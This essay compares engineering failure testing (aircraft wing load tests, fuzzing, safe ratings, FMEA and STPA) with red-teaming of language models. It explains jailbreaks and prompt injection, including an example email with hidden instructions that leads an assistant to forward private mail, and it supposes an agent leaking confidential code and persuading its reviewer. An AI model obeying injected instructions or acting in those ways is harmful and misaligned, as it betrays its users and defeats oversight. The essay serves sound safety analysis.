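# Adversarial testing in engineering and the red-teaming of large language models

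## What is being tested, and the terms used

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a product fail. Aircraft makers and software firms use it to learn how a design fails and how far conditions must depart from ordinary use before it does. In the last few years, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have adopted a similar practice called red-teaming.

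In a ground test on 14 January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upward until they snapped. The wings had to carry 150 per cent of the heaviest load expected in service, and Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking load as 154 per cent. According to Aviation Week, the wings broke where the engineers had predicted. In August 2023, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to question eight language models until the models misbehaved. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one task was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number.

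The wing test checks a calculation. In *Then & Now Under Stress*, Hoversten quotes Boeing's head of development for the later 787, who described the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test". If the wing breaks where the analysis predicted, engineers have grounds to trust the same analysis for loads they never apply. The chatbot test has no such calculation to check, because nobody can work out from a model's design which question will draw the forbidden answer. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls the design of defences for such systems "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". A participant who gets the card number shows that at least one way to get it exists, but one who fails after an hour may have missed a way that works.

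### Terms from engineering

- An edge case is an input or condition at or near the limit of what a system's designers meant it to handle. For a program that works out people's ages, a birthday on 29 February is an edge case.
- A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail, as distinct from the cause and the consequence. In a load test of Boeing's 777X, which The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* describes, extreme compression (the cause) made the skin under the fuselage buckle and rupture (the failure mode), which in flight could have meant the loss of the aircraft (the consequence).
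- The operating envelope is the range of conditions within which testers have shown a system to work. A speed that the drawings of a new aircraft allow, but that no test pilot has yet flown, lies outside the envelope.
- The breakdown point is the condition or load at which a system stops working, such as 154 per cent for the 777's wings. A structure has many of these points, because it gives way at one load when bent upward and at another when twisted, and together they bound its breakdown envelope.
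- The margin is the distance between the worst condition that anyone expects in use and the breakdown point. A bridge that will never carry more than 40 tonnes at once, and that collapses at 100, has a margin of 60 tonnes.

The law requires a safety margin for aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the limit load as the maximum load expected in service and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must support for at least three seconds. If L is the limit load and B is the breaking load, the margin as a share of the limit load is (B − L) / L, which is 0.54 for the 777's wings. The 777X broke at 1.48 times the limit load, so its margin was 0.48, which is substantial but below the required 0.5.

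This subtraction requires both L and B. Language models have no agreed L, and testers measure B, if at all, in units that vary between tests.

### How a language model answers

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. NIST lists limiting users' access to this setting as a possible defence, because doing so makes some attacks less effective.

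As a result, the same question can get a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for some question. A tester who asks once will see a refusal 99.9 per cent of the time and may well record a pass. If a thousand users each ask once, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one gets the forbidden answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Wings also vary from one to the next, which is why the Code of Federal Regulations calls for material correction factors on test results, but a single copy of a language model can vary from one answer to the next.

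A model first learns from a very large body of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then give it safety training, which teaches it how to respond and what to decline. This makes the model likely to refuse the kinds of request that the training covered. NIST describes two kinds of gap. Some requests, such as those in a less common language, can fall outside what the safety training covered even though the model can understand them. Others create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

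Most chatbots combine a model with filters, which are separate programs that check the user's text, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if they detect something harmful. A tester has to know whether the filters were on, because the model alone and the whole product are different systems. If a model lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests and a filter misses 1 in 100, the pair would let through 1 in 10,000 only if their failures were independent. NIST warns that filters built on language models may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor, which would let more harmful requests through.

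Many models now also take actions as part of agents. NIST defines an agent as a software system that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to select and call a function (such as running code or opening a web page), and includes the result in the next prompt. A failing agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone checks what it did, whereas a failing chatbot produces bad text that a person may or may not use.

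Test results are likely to go out of date sooner for a language model than for a jet wing. Hoversten puts a jet's working life at roughly twenty years, and the wing's design stays the same throughout. Developers replace language models within months, and they can change a product's filters or standing instructions without changing its name. NIST accordingly describes evaluations as measuring vulnerability "at a particular moment in time". A result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because somebody may invent a new attack.

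### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. CSET's account begins with American military simulations during the Cold War. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for teams that attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

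The use of the term "red-teaming" for AI has critics. In computer security a red team imitates a real intruder, whereas most participants in an AI exercise type questions into a chatbot. CSET, following other experts, considers this closer to the boundary testing or stress testing of software. On that view, load tests are the better comparison. Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, while AI companies now apply it to a finished model and neglect the users, software and institutions around it. The method's military origin is also weak evidence that it works, since the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called the department's own record with red teams "mixed at best".

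A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, to divert it from its user's task. For example, the owner of an email assistant jailbreaks it by talking it into explaining how to make a poison. A prompt injection occurs when a stranger sends the owner an email with hidden instructions to forward private mail and the assistant complies, making the owner the victim. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel.

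The programmer Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text that a user enters runs as a command. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer. This includes cases where a user types instructions to override the application's own. NIST calls these cases direct prompt injection, and uses "indirect" when the text comes from a third party. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind. The distinction affects what a test must include, since a conversation is enough to look for jailbreaks, but prompt injection tests need emails, web pages or files for the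 model to read.

A threat model is a description of the attacker, including their goal, access, skill and resources. The attacker might be a single amateur with a weekend and an ordinary account, or a funded group with its own copy of the model. A threat model is partly like the limit load for a wing, since it sets the worst that the system has to withstand, but an attacker looks for weak points and a gust of wind does not. A test result also holds only for attackers no stronger than the testers. According to NIST, current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do.

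Systems can also fail with no attacker present. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. This happens to a bridge designed for 1930s traffic when heavier lorries start using it. It happens to a language model when people write in a dialect that was rare in the training data, or give the model a kind of task that no tester thought of.

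### Can it fail, how often, and how hard is it?

Reports on the safety of language models often treat three different questions as one: whether a model can fail, how often it fails in ordinary use, and how hard it is to make it fail.

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that its testers found them in every system they tested. Every aircraft wing also breaks under enough load, so knowing only that a system can fail is of little use to a buyer or a regulator.

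Red-teaming cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because that requires counting failures among ordinary requests, and red teams choose inputs that are likely to cause failure. If a service answers ten million requests a day and one in a million goes wrong without any attack, it fails ten times a day, but a team that tried a few thousand everyday questions would probably see no failures. Conversely, a model that an expert can break in minutes may behave well for nearly everyone who isn't trying to break it. NIST draws the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, and adds that there can be a trade-off between the two, since systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack.

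The remaining question is how hard it is to make a model fail, which is the closest to what the engineer asks about the wing. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Every model in the talk was still jailbroken eventually, so anyone who asked only whether the models could fail would have recorded no progress.

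The difficulty of jailbreaking a model can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This result is consistent with AISI's finding that every system broke, because FAR.AI's team searched with only one set of attacks and may have missed a cheaper one.

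Hours and dollars at least allow a rough counterpart of the margin, namely the effort a successful attack takes minus the effort the attackers in the threat model can spend. This margin can disappear suddenly, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person needs almost no effort to use it. By contrast, Boeing did not weaken the wings of other 777s by breaking one pair.

How closely does the testing of language models follow engineers' norms for testing to failure, and where does it depart from them? The evidence comes from studies of how red teams work, statistics and measurement theory, controlled experiments, systems in daily use, accident reports, and the documents in which developers justify a release. These sources differ in which of the three questions they address. For example, accident counts bear on how often models fail, while timed attacks by experts bear on how hard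 it is to make them fail.

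## How engineers test to failure

Airliners, computer programs, safes and automated vehicles fail in different ways, and engineers have developed different methods for finding out how. Aviation has the most detailed rules, software testing has the cheapest methods, and security laboratories grade products by how well they resist a human attacker. Automated vehicles are in one respect the closest to language models, because nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet on the road. The four practices yield seven norms for judging how language models are tested.

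### Airframes

Pulling out of a dive loads the wings far more heavily than cruising does, so the rules for large airliners derive the limit load from specified manoeuvres and gusts. Sieker (2012), in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, gives the manoeuvre limits with the flaps retracted as 2.5 g upward and 1 g downward, where 1 g is the load in level flight. Multiplying the upward limit by the safety factor of 1.5 gives an ultimate load of 3.75 g.

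The European rules use the same factor and the same three seconds at ultimate load as the American ones. *CS 25.301 Loads*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, and the rules that follow it set two requirements. The structure must withstand limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and it must withstand ultimate load without failing, though it may stay bent afterwards. The manufacturer must show this for every critical loading condition.

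Manufacturers cannot break enough aircraft to cover every condition, so they rely mostly on calculation to prove that a structure is strong enough. EASA expects more physical testing for newer kinds of structure. Manufacturers typically test a new kind of structure to limit and ultimate load, whereas a close derivative of a tested design may need no new test. In the United States, *Proof of structure*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, permits analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

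When no reliable analysis exists, EASA accepts proof by testing alone. But if a part has no backup to take over its load, the manufacturer must test it at higher loads, because the specimen may be stronger than average. For metal parts the extra factor can be 1.15, which raises the required load from 1.5 to 1.725 times the limit load. By the same logic, a product whose behaviour nobody can calculate should need a larger safety margin than a wing.

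The estimate of the limit load can also be wrong, so EASA expects manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that their methods are already reliable. If the analysis underpredicts the loads, they should find the faulty step rather than just apply a blanket correction. The test flights generally need not exceed about 80 per cent of limit load.

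Test pilots approach the highest speeds in a procedure called envelope expansion. One of the main dangers is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a wing off within seconds. Engineers monitor the damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away. They start at a low speed, shake the structure, and compare the measured damping with the prediction. If the two agree, the pilot flies a little faster and they repeat the measurement.

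Flutter begins at the speed where damping falls to zero, and engineers can estimate that speed without reaching it. Suppose the damping is 4 per cent at 300 knots, 3 per cent at 340 and 2 per cent at 380. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 460 knots. Tech Briefs, a magazine that publishes summaries of NASA engineering, describes a 15 per cent margin for error. In this example, that margin would put the edge of the flight envelope at 400 knots.

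The straight line can be misleading because damping sometimes collapses over a small range of speed. For this reason, the Code of Federal Regulations requires flight tests to show a proper margin of damping at every speed up to the test maximum, with no large and rapid drop near that maximum. A pilot quoted in Flight Training (2019) says that even professional test pilots "creep up on" an aircraft's maximum permitted speed.

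Aircraft makers normally stop short of flutter in flight, but NASA (2023) flew the X-56A, an uncrewed experimental aircraft, past the onset of flutter while an automatic control system suppressed the vibration. Otherwise, engineers look for the breaking point on the ground, where they can destroy a structure without risking a crew.

Airbus did this with the A380, the world's largest passenger airliner, in a test rig in Toulouse. The engineers first took the wings to limit load. In one trial, Flight International reported, they held that load for about 45 minutes while they tested the spoilers and ailerons, the movable surfaces that help to control the aircraft. In February 2006 they continued towards ultimate load. Both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their normal position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome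 A380 structural test failure* (2006). HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) reports that the wings broke 3.3 per cent short of the target. The breaking load was therefore about 1.5 × 0.967 = 1.45 times the limit load, a margin of 0.45 where the rules required 0.5.

The calculation had been accurate to within about 3 per cent, but Airbus's head of engineering said that the wing had "no margin at ultimate load" on paper because the company had been saving weight. A wing designed to meet the requirement exactly has an even chance of failing the test if the prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low. Airbus's earlier A340-500/600 wing had more margin, and engineers loaded a 21-metre section of it to nearly twice its limit load.

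EASA's guidance calls for an investigation into the cause of a failure below ultimate load. The investigation may lead to a better analysis, a redesign or more testing. Whether the manufacturer has to test again depends on how well it understands the failure and on whether the test can validate the analysis. Within weeks, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority owner EADS, said, "The static test of the wing will not be redone," Flight International reported.

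Airbus strengthened the wing instead. The journalist Kingsley-Jones reported that workers were fitting interim reinforcements to aircraft on the production line while engineers redesigned the underlying parts. EASA had approved the approach but not yet the reinforcements themselves. The changes added about 30 kilograms, and the A380 received its certificate in December 2006. A contributor to *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, an online discussion among safety specialists, wrote that Airbus "got away with it" without repeating the destructive test. That is a little harsh, since EASA's guidance allows this outcome, but the evidence that the strengthened wing reaches 1.5 is a calculation, which engineers corrected after breaking a weaker wing.

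### Software

Software testers look for inputs that expose mistakes, because a program has no single load that they can increase. One of the oldest methods, boundary-value analysis, concentrates on the edges of each permitted range because programmers often get these wrong.

Suppose a ticket program should accept ages from 0 to 120 and give a discount from 18 to 25 inclusive. The tester tries the values on either side of each edge: −1 and 0, 17 and 18, 25 and 26, 120 and 121. If the programmer wrote "greater than 18" instead of "18 or over", only the input 18 would reveal the mistake, and it is one of the eight tests. A tester who picked valid ages at random would have a 1 in 121 chance of choosing 18 each time, and would need 84 attempts for an even chance of finding the mistake.

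Boundary-value testing depends on a specification that defines the limits. It also requires many more tests when inputs interact. Five inputs with eight boundary values each have 8^5 = 32,768 combinations, so testers usually vary one input at a time and can miss a fault that appears only when two inputs are extreme together. Free text is also difficult to test this way because sentences do not lie on a scale where a tester could find the value next to the limit.

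Fuzzing requires much less knowledge of the program. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or distorted input and records when it fails. The name comes from a project that Barton Miller assigned to a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. The idea came after a storm, when noise on a telephone line inserted stray characters into someone's commands and crashed several programs.

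Miller, Fredriksen and So turned this accident into an experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; published in a journal in 1990). They tested 88 utilities, the small programs that come with UNIX, such as text editors and mail programs. Their program, fuzz, generated random characters. They tested most utilities with four mixtures of characters, each in streams of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes. A script ran each utility and saved any input that crashed it, so that the team could reproduce the failure and look for the cause.

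They also kept the definition of failure simple. A utility failed if it crashed or hung (ran indefinitely without responding properly). Any other ending counted as a success, even if the output was wrong. The table gives their results.

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| SCO Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
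| IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

IBM had put AIX through commercial product testing before release, yet random input still made a quarter of its utilities fail. Many of the faults arose because the programmer had set aside a fixed amount of memory for an input and never checked whether the input fitted. One of the faults involved the same programming practice that had let the internet worm of 1988 into computers.

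In another case, random testing, or fuzzing, crashed a command interpreter that copied the user's text into an error message and passed it to a routine that treated part of it as formatting instructions. A person who understood the cause then wrote a variant that made the program print spaces almost without end. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between data and instructions, and the same combination of random testing and human insight recurs in attacks on language models.

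Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained. Their method does allow a fair comparison between systems, because every system receives the same kinds of input and nobody has to judge whether an answer is acceptable. When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995, the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, a later repetition, reported crashes or hangs in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS, or between 12 and 19 per cent. Some of the faults had been in the code for many years.

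### Security products

Laboratories test safes by having people attack them, and they express the result as a time. Under UL 687, a standard from the American testing organisation UL, a safe is rated TL-15 if its door holds out for 15 minutes against hand tools, drills and similar equipment. The clock runs only while a tool is at work on the safe, so the testers can rest and plan without using up the 15 minutes. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it.

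Higher ratings cover longer attacks and more tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, while ratings that begin with TRTL add cutting torches. The suffix "x6" means the rating covers all six sides of the safe, not just the door. None of these ratings means a safe is unbreakable. A shop with a TL-15 safe still needs an alarm that brings help before the burglars finish, and the rating doesn't cover attacks with a torch.

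AISI reports the hours experts take to jailbreak a model, much as a safe's rating gives the minutes it resists a break-in. Both figures mean little without a list of the tools the attackers could use.

Computer security has a broader measure called attack potential. It is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards and network equipment. The evaluator describes the easiest attack that would work and gives it points for five kinds of effort. The points below come from version 3.1 of the evaluation manual.

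| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, and so on to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

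An attack that takes two weeks of work by one expert, with restricted design documents, easy access and standard equipment, scores 2 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 12 points. The manual classes attacks of 10 to 13 points as needing "enhanced-basic" potential, so a product with this weakness resists only attackers of the lowest grade, "basic". A product counts as resistant to attackers of "high" potential only if no practicable attack on it scores below 25 points.

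A committee set the points by judgement, and nobody has shown that a month of work should count as much as moderately difficult access. Calculating a total still requires an evaluator to state what kind of attacker a claim covers. The smart-card industry scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it, because repeating a known attack takes less effort.

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a captured machine takes far longer. Security engineers apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers and assume, when they evaluate a system, that the attacker knows its design.

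The Common Criteria follow the principle only in part. Evaluators at the higher levels receive the product's design documents, much as safe testers study the drawings before an attack. However, an attack that requires critical inside knowledge earns 11 points, so keeping the design secret improves the product's score. Secrecy does slow some attackers down, but one leak removes that advantage from every copy of the product at once.

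### Automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles first limit their claims to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the driving system to work, including road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, without snow. Designers can declare a domain before anyone has tested it, which distinguishes it from the operating envelope. Testing must then show that the envelope covers the domain. The vehicle also needs a way to detect that it is about to leave the domain and to stop safely.

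A vehicle with no broken parts can do something dangerous even inside its domain. Its camera may work perfectly while its software mistakes a picture of a cyclist on the back of a bus for a real cyclist and brakes in fast traffic. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the design is inadequate for a situation or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. Language models mostly have this second kind of problem, because the software is usually running correctly when a model gives a forbidden answer.

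ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's response would be hazardous. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can test known scenarios. For example, they put the bus with the picture on a track or in a simulator, vary the light and the distance, and check whether the car brakes. If it does, they improve the software or exclude such situations from the operational design domain.

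Developers can't write tests for scenarios they haven't thought of, so they search for unknown hazards by driving long distances on varied roads and by simulating random combinations of conditions. Once they discover a scenario, they can treat it like the known ones. They must set criteria for acceptable risk and targets for the search in advance, though how much driving is enough is a hard statistical question. The search continues after vehicles are sold, as the standard also covers monitoring them in use.

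After two Lockheed Electra airliners crashed, investigators found a form of flutter that the designers had not anticipated, in which an engine and its propeller wobbled and shook the wing until it broke. Lockheed announced the cause in May 1960 and finished modifying the Electras by July 1961, in a programme budgeted at $25 million. In the terms of ISO 21448, the crashes turned an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.

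### Seven norms

The following norms come from the four practices together. No single practice keeps all of them equally well.

1. A declared domain of use: the maker states the conditions in which the product should work.
2. A prior list of hazards: before testing, engineers list the ways in which the product could cause harm, for example with failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through a design part by part.
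3. A load raised by steps until failure: testers increase the difficulty gradually, so that they learn where the product breaks and how it behaves on the way there.
4. A stated attacker or load: the result names what the product withstood, such as 1.5 times limit load, or 15 minutes against drills.
5. An acceptance criterion fixed beforehand: everyone knows before the test which result counts as a pass.
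6. Containment of the test: a failure during the test harms nobody outside it.
7. Correction, retest and learning from the field: engineers fix what failed, test the repaired product, and keep collecting failures from products in use.

The practices differ most over norm 3. Airframe engineers can increase a single load until the structure breaks. A test of a safe stops when the rated time is up, so a TL-15 rating gives only a lower bound on how long the safe can resist attack. The three input lengths in the UNIX study give a very rough scale of difficulty, since longer inputs are not reliably harder. An automated vehicle can face rain, glare and traffic at once, and engineers have no agreed way to combine them into a single load.

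Norm 5 is easiest to keep when the criterion is a physical event, such as a broken wing or a hole of a given size. It also matters who watches the test. Airbus Defence & Space's *A400M wing passes critical test* (2010) records that two EASA representatives attended the ultimate-load test of the A400M military transport. After a disappointing and expensive result with the A380, Airbus reinforced the wing, and the required factor stayed at 1.5.

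To meet norm 6, a wing rig needs little more than distance and a barrier. Software testers have to be more careful, because at least one of the utilities in the UNIX study crashed the whole operating system when it failed. A vehicle on a public road is the hardest of the three to contain, and developers have relied on human safety drivers to take over in time.

Engineers have broken several of these norms, sometimes with permission. The A380 was not retested, a departure from norm 7 that the regulator's guidance allowed. EASA can also certify an aircraft before the end of full-scale fatigue testing, which repeats the loads of many flights to find slow damage, if it has approved a plan for completing the work. The test can stay ahead of the ageing of aircraft in service, but passengers fly before it is finished. The A380's fatigue test produced cracks in the front spar of the wing. EASA's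 *Wings*, a revision of a directive from May 2012, covers the inspection and repair of affected aircraft that were by then in airline service.

Norm 1 fails when nothing enforces the declared domain. Tesla's manual declared the roads for which Autopilot was designed, but after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that drivers could still use it on other roads. The board recommended that manufacturers build in limits to prevent this.

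The makers of the Mifare Classic, a chip that many cities used in travel cards, ignored Kerckhoffs's principle and kept its cipher secret. Researchers worked out the design from the chip itself and by 2008 had shown how weak it was. The claim of security had assumed an attacker who did not know the design, which is a poor assumption under norm 4 for a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

The clearest breach of norm 7 comes from UNIX. In an email quoted by McVoy (2022), Douglas McIlroy, who worked on UNIX at Bell Labs, recalled that his colleague Dennis Ritchie once fed a line of 2,000 characters to every program in the main directory. Many of them crashed. McIlroy wrote that nobody was surprised and nobody fixed the programs, although the excuse that real users would never type such a line was no longer credible. Some years later, Miller's students used random characters to find the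 same kind of fault.

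## How testers choose what to test

Nobody can test everything, so testers have to choose what to look for. Engineers in aviation and the car industry base that choice on a hazard analysis, which they do before testing. It is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Published accounts of AI red-teaming seldom describe such a search. Red teams more often take their targets from existing lists of harmful requests, their own judgement of what matters, or the damage an attacker could do with a particular product.

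### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, since the 1940s, when it began in military technology. They divide a product or process into parts or steps. For each one they write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what the effect would be and which existing check might catch it. They then give three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity: how bad the effect would be.
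- Occurrence: how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection: how likely the existing checks are to miss it, where 10 means that they almost certainly would.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams usually deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose a shop that sells household appliances puts a chatbot on its website. One row of the analysis might look like this.

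| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the return period as 60 days instead of 30 | An old policy page is still among the documents the model reads | Customer sends a product back too late and gets no refund | Staff read 1 conversation in 200 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |

The shop removes the old page and adds a program that compares any return period in an answer with the current policy. The team lowers occurrence to 2 and detection to 3. Severity stays at 5 because a wrong answer would cost the customer as much as before. The new risk priority number is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30.

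Multiplying the scores can rank a dangerous failure too low. In another row, the chatbot might tell a customer whose heater smells of burning to keep using it. The team gives this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which makes 160, so a possible house fire ranks below a lost refund. The scores are only rankings, and a 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table of priorities that puts severity first.

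Occurrence, the score for how often a failure happens, is the hardest score to give a chatbot. A pump manufacturer can look up how many pumps came back under warranty, but a new chatbot has no such record, and red-teaming doesn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. A newly published jailbreak can also raise the score from 2 to 9 overnight.

### Accidents without a broken part

FMEA suits machines whose accidents start when a part breaks, but software made accidents without a broken part more common. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent. Sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated it as the touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. On that account nothing had broken, because the sensors had detected a real movement and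 the software had done what its programmers wrote.

In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed that engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that methods which examined one component at a time had failed to capture the new hazards that came with software. Leveson and John Thomas later turned her idea into a four-step analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA.

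1. Losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned cannot accept, such as an injured customer. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. For the shop, one hazard is that a customer keeps using a dangerous heater after contacting the chatbot.
2. Control structure. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The shop's safety team issues recall notices, the web team writes the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot advises the customer or passes the conversation to a member of staff. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback.
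3. Unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard if it is missing, if it is present but wrong for the situation, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Loss scenarios. The analysts work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

For example, a chatbot may have a command that passes a conversation to staff. It is unsafe for the chatbot not to give this command when a customer reports a burning smell. It is also unsafe to pass the customer to an empty desk at night, to spend twenty minutes on troubleshooting first, or to take the conversation back before anyone has replied. In a loss scenario for the missing command, the safety team might email the call centre about a faulty heater while nobody tells the web team. The chatbot's instructions then never mention the fault, so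 the chatbot doesn't give the command even though the model and the filter are working normally.

Testers can derive a test from each unsafe control action. Here, they would describe the smell in many ways, at different hours, and check whether the conversation reaches a person in time. The loss scenario also suggests adding the web team to the mailing list, a repair that testers could not find by questioning the chatbot.

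STPA does not score likelihood. This helps with a new product that has no failure record, but it leaves the team with a long list and no built-in way to rank it.

### STPA applied to AI

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who used them. They then used both methods to analyse each of three processes: how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with other software, and how artists use the result. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or roughly 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the interviews and workshops. The researchers found social and ethical risks with both methods, although engineers had devised neither for that purpose. They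 called the work illustrative and did not claim it was complete.

*From Silos to Systems* takes STPA further, with three cases:

- a program in the Netherlands that warns doctors of dangerous infections in premature babies;
- a program under development in Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a person approving each dose;
- picture-generating systems that artists use to make storyboards for films.

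The depth of the research varied. For the infection warnings, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin program, she met two researchers every month for eight months.

The infection case is the clearest example of a hazard that testing the model alone could miss. An auditor might find the model's accuracy acceptable and its results fair, but a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong result or misread an alert. The hazard also depends on hospital policy. Doctors who may ignore the alerts can treat them as advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on them, the program in effect controls the doctors, and the same error becomes harder to stop.

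Some causes came from how companies organise their work. The people who develop a model often use data that another group collected earlier, and they have no way to report problems back to that group. In the storyboard case, the analyst responsible for safety requirements might have too little time to review the data before launch, and the product could have a badly designed filter as a result. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also added a type of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually include, in which retraining, an update or a new use gives a system abilities that its safeguards were not built for.

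They argue that a model audit would have missed the hazard in the infection program, but they did not test this by having auditors examine it. They acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the result, and they recommend that several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all AI systems. None of the three was an agent that runs code or sends email.

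*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) considers a hypothetical agent that an AI company lets run experiments on confidential code. The danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, concentrated on one of each, and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes.

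Several of those causes lay outside the model. Staff might notice an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers wanted the research finished and the security team lacked the authority to insist. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nobody had built a check that it worked. The agent might persuade the person reviewing its work to approve something suspicious. A red team that only questioned the model would not find the organisational causes.

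According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several factors that the safety case would need to address. He also says that the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same factors. He worked from a published scenario, without a company's information about a real system, so the study shows that STPA can generate plausible causes but not that those causes occur.

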